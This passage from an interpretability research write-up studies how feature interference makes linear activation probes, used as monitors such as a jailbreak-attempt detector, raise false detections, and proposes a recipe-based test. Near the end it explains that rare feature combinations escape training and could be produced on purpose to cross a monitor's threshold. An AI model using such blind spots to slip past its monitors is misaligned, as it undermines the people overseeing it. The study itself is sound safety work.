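4. Read the probe on the last token, and use a sparse autoencoder to check that the swaps increase the number of active features there.
5. Compare both the false-detection rate and the spread of the readings between versions.

If interference adds to other noise of variance σ², the total variance should be σ² + k/n for features of strength 1 in random directions, so a plot of variance against *k* should be a rising straight line. The variance takes far fewer recipes to measure than the false-detection rate. With 1,000 recipes for each version, the variance can be estimated to within about 4.5 per cent, whereas counting 100 false detections at *k* = 20 in the layer of 1,000 neurons would take about half a million recipes.

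The researcher should check whether one kind of swap, such as adding a farm, raises the reading whenever it occurs. If it does, the probe has probably learned a related concept. As a further control, the researcher should repeat the test with swaps whose features hardly overlap with the probe's direction. These swaps raise *k* but should add little interference, so if they cause just as many false detections, something other than interference is responsible, such as the odd style of a recipe full of jokes and dates.

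Another check is to mention a dog in every recipe. In Vompa's analysis, interference affects present features almost as much as absent ones, so the dog feature's readings should spread out about as much as they do in recipes that don't mention a dog, causing more missed detections.

If the probe reads the activations after the model has rescaled them to a fixed size, the false-detection rate may stay flat as *k* grows, even though the signal shrinks and present features become harder to tell from absent ones. The researcher should therefore compare the spread of the readings with the gap between readings on recipes that mention a dog and recipes that don't.

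### Do trained probes learn to avoid interference?

The estimates for random directions may be too pessimistic, because training can reduce a probe's response to features that often cause errors. Suppose another feature's direction overlaps with the target's by 0.3, the two features occur independently, and all other interference has a variance of 0.04 in every direction. We can then calculate the ratio of the best linear probe's response to the other feature to its response to the target.

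| How often the other feature is active in training | Remaining response |
|---|---|
| Half of inputs | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.29 |

The probe almost eliminates the common interference but leaves the rare kind nearly unchanged. Making it orthogonal to another feature's direction removes some of the target's signal, so this is worthwhile only if the other feature is active often enough. A probe on *n* neurons can be orthogonal to at most *n* − 1 independent directions, so it cannot avoid interference from every feature in a layer that represents many more than *n*.

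Cunningham and colleagues' probe is some evidence that this kind of learning works. At a threshold that flagged 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it missed about 1.4 per cent of jailbreak attempts. The probe read every layer of the model, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. Reading more layers provides more neurons, but it may not reduce interference in proportion, because many of the same features are active in neighbouring layers.

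Rare combinations of features are a harder test for a monitor because its training set may not include them. Suppose three features each add 0.2 to the readout of an absent one, and each is independently active on 1 per cent of tokens. Together they push the readout past a threshold of 0.5, but all three are active on only one token in a million. A training set of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 per cent chance of including an example. The combination would occur about 1,000 times in a billion monitored tokens, and someone who deliberately looked for it could produce it much more often.

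Average measures of interference can hide rare but strong interactions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) measures the interaction between two features as the product of their overlap, how often they are active together, and how strong they are when both are active, so frequent weak interactions can score the same as rare strong ones. For example, with an overlap of 0.1, a feature of strength 1 that accompanies the target on 10 per cent of inputs has the same score as a feature of strength 10 that accompanies it on 1 per cent. But the weaker feature adds only 0.1 to the target's readout, while the stronger one adds 1, which is enough to cross a threshold of 0.5 when the target is absent.

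More training data may not solve the problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that a boundary that is straight in terms of the features may not stay straight once a layer compresses them into fewer neurons. In that case, no linear probe can classify every combination of features correctly.

The recipe test could measure how much training protects a probe from false detections. A researcher could train the probe on some combinations of swaps and withhold others, keeping the number of active features and their total overlap with the probe's direction the same in both groups. If training protects only against familiar interference, the withheld combinations should cause more false detections. If the two groups have similar rates, both well below the estimate for random directions, the protection extends to new combinations, and the estimate is too pessimistic for that monitor.
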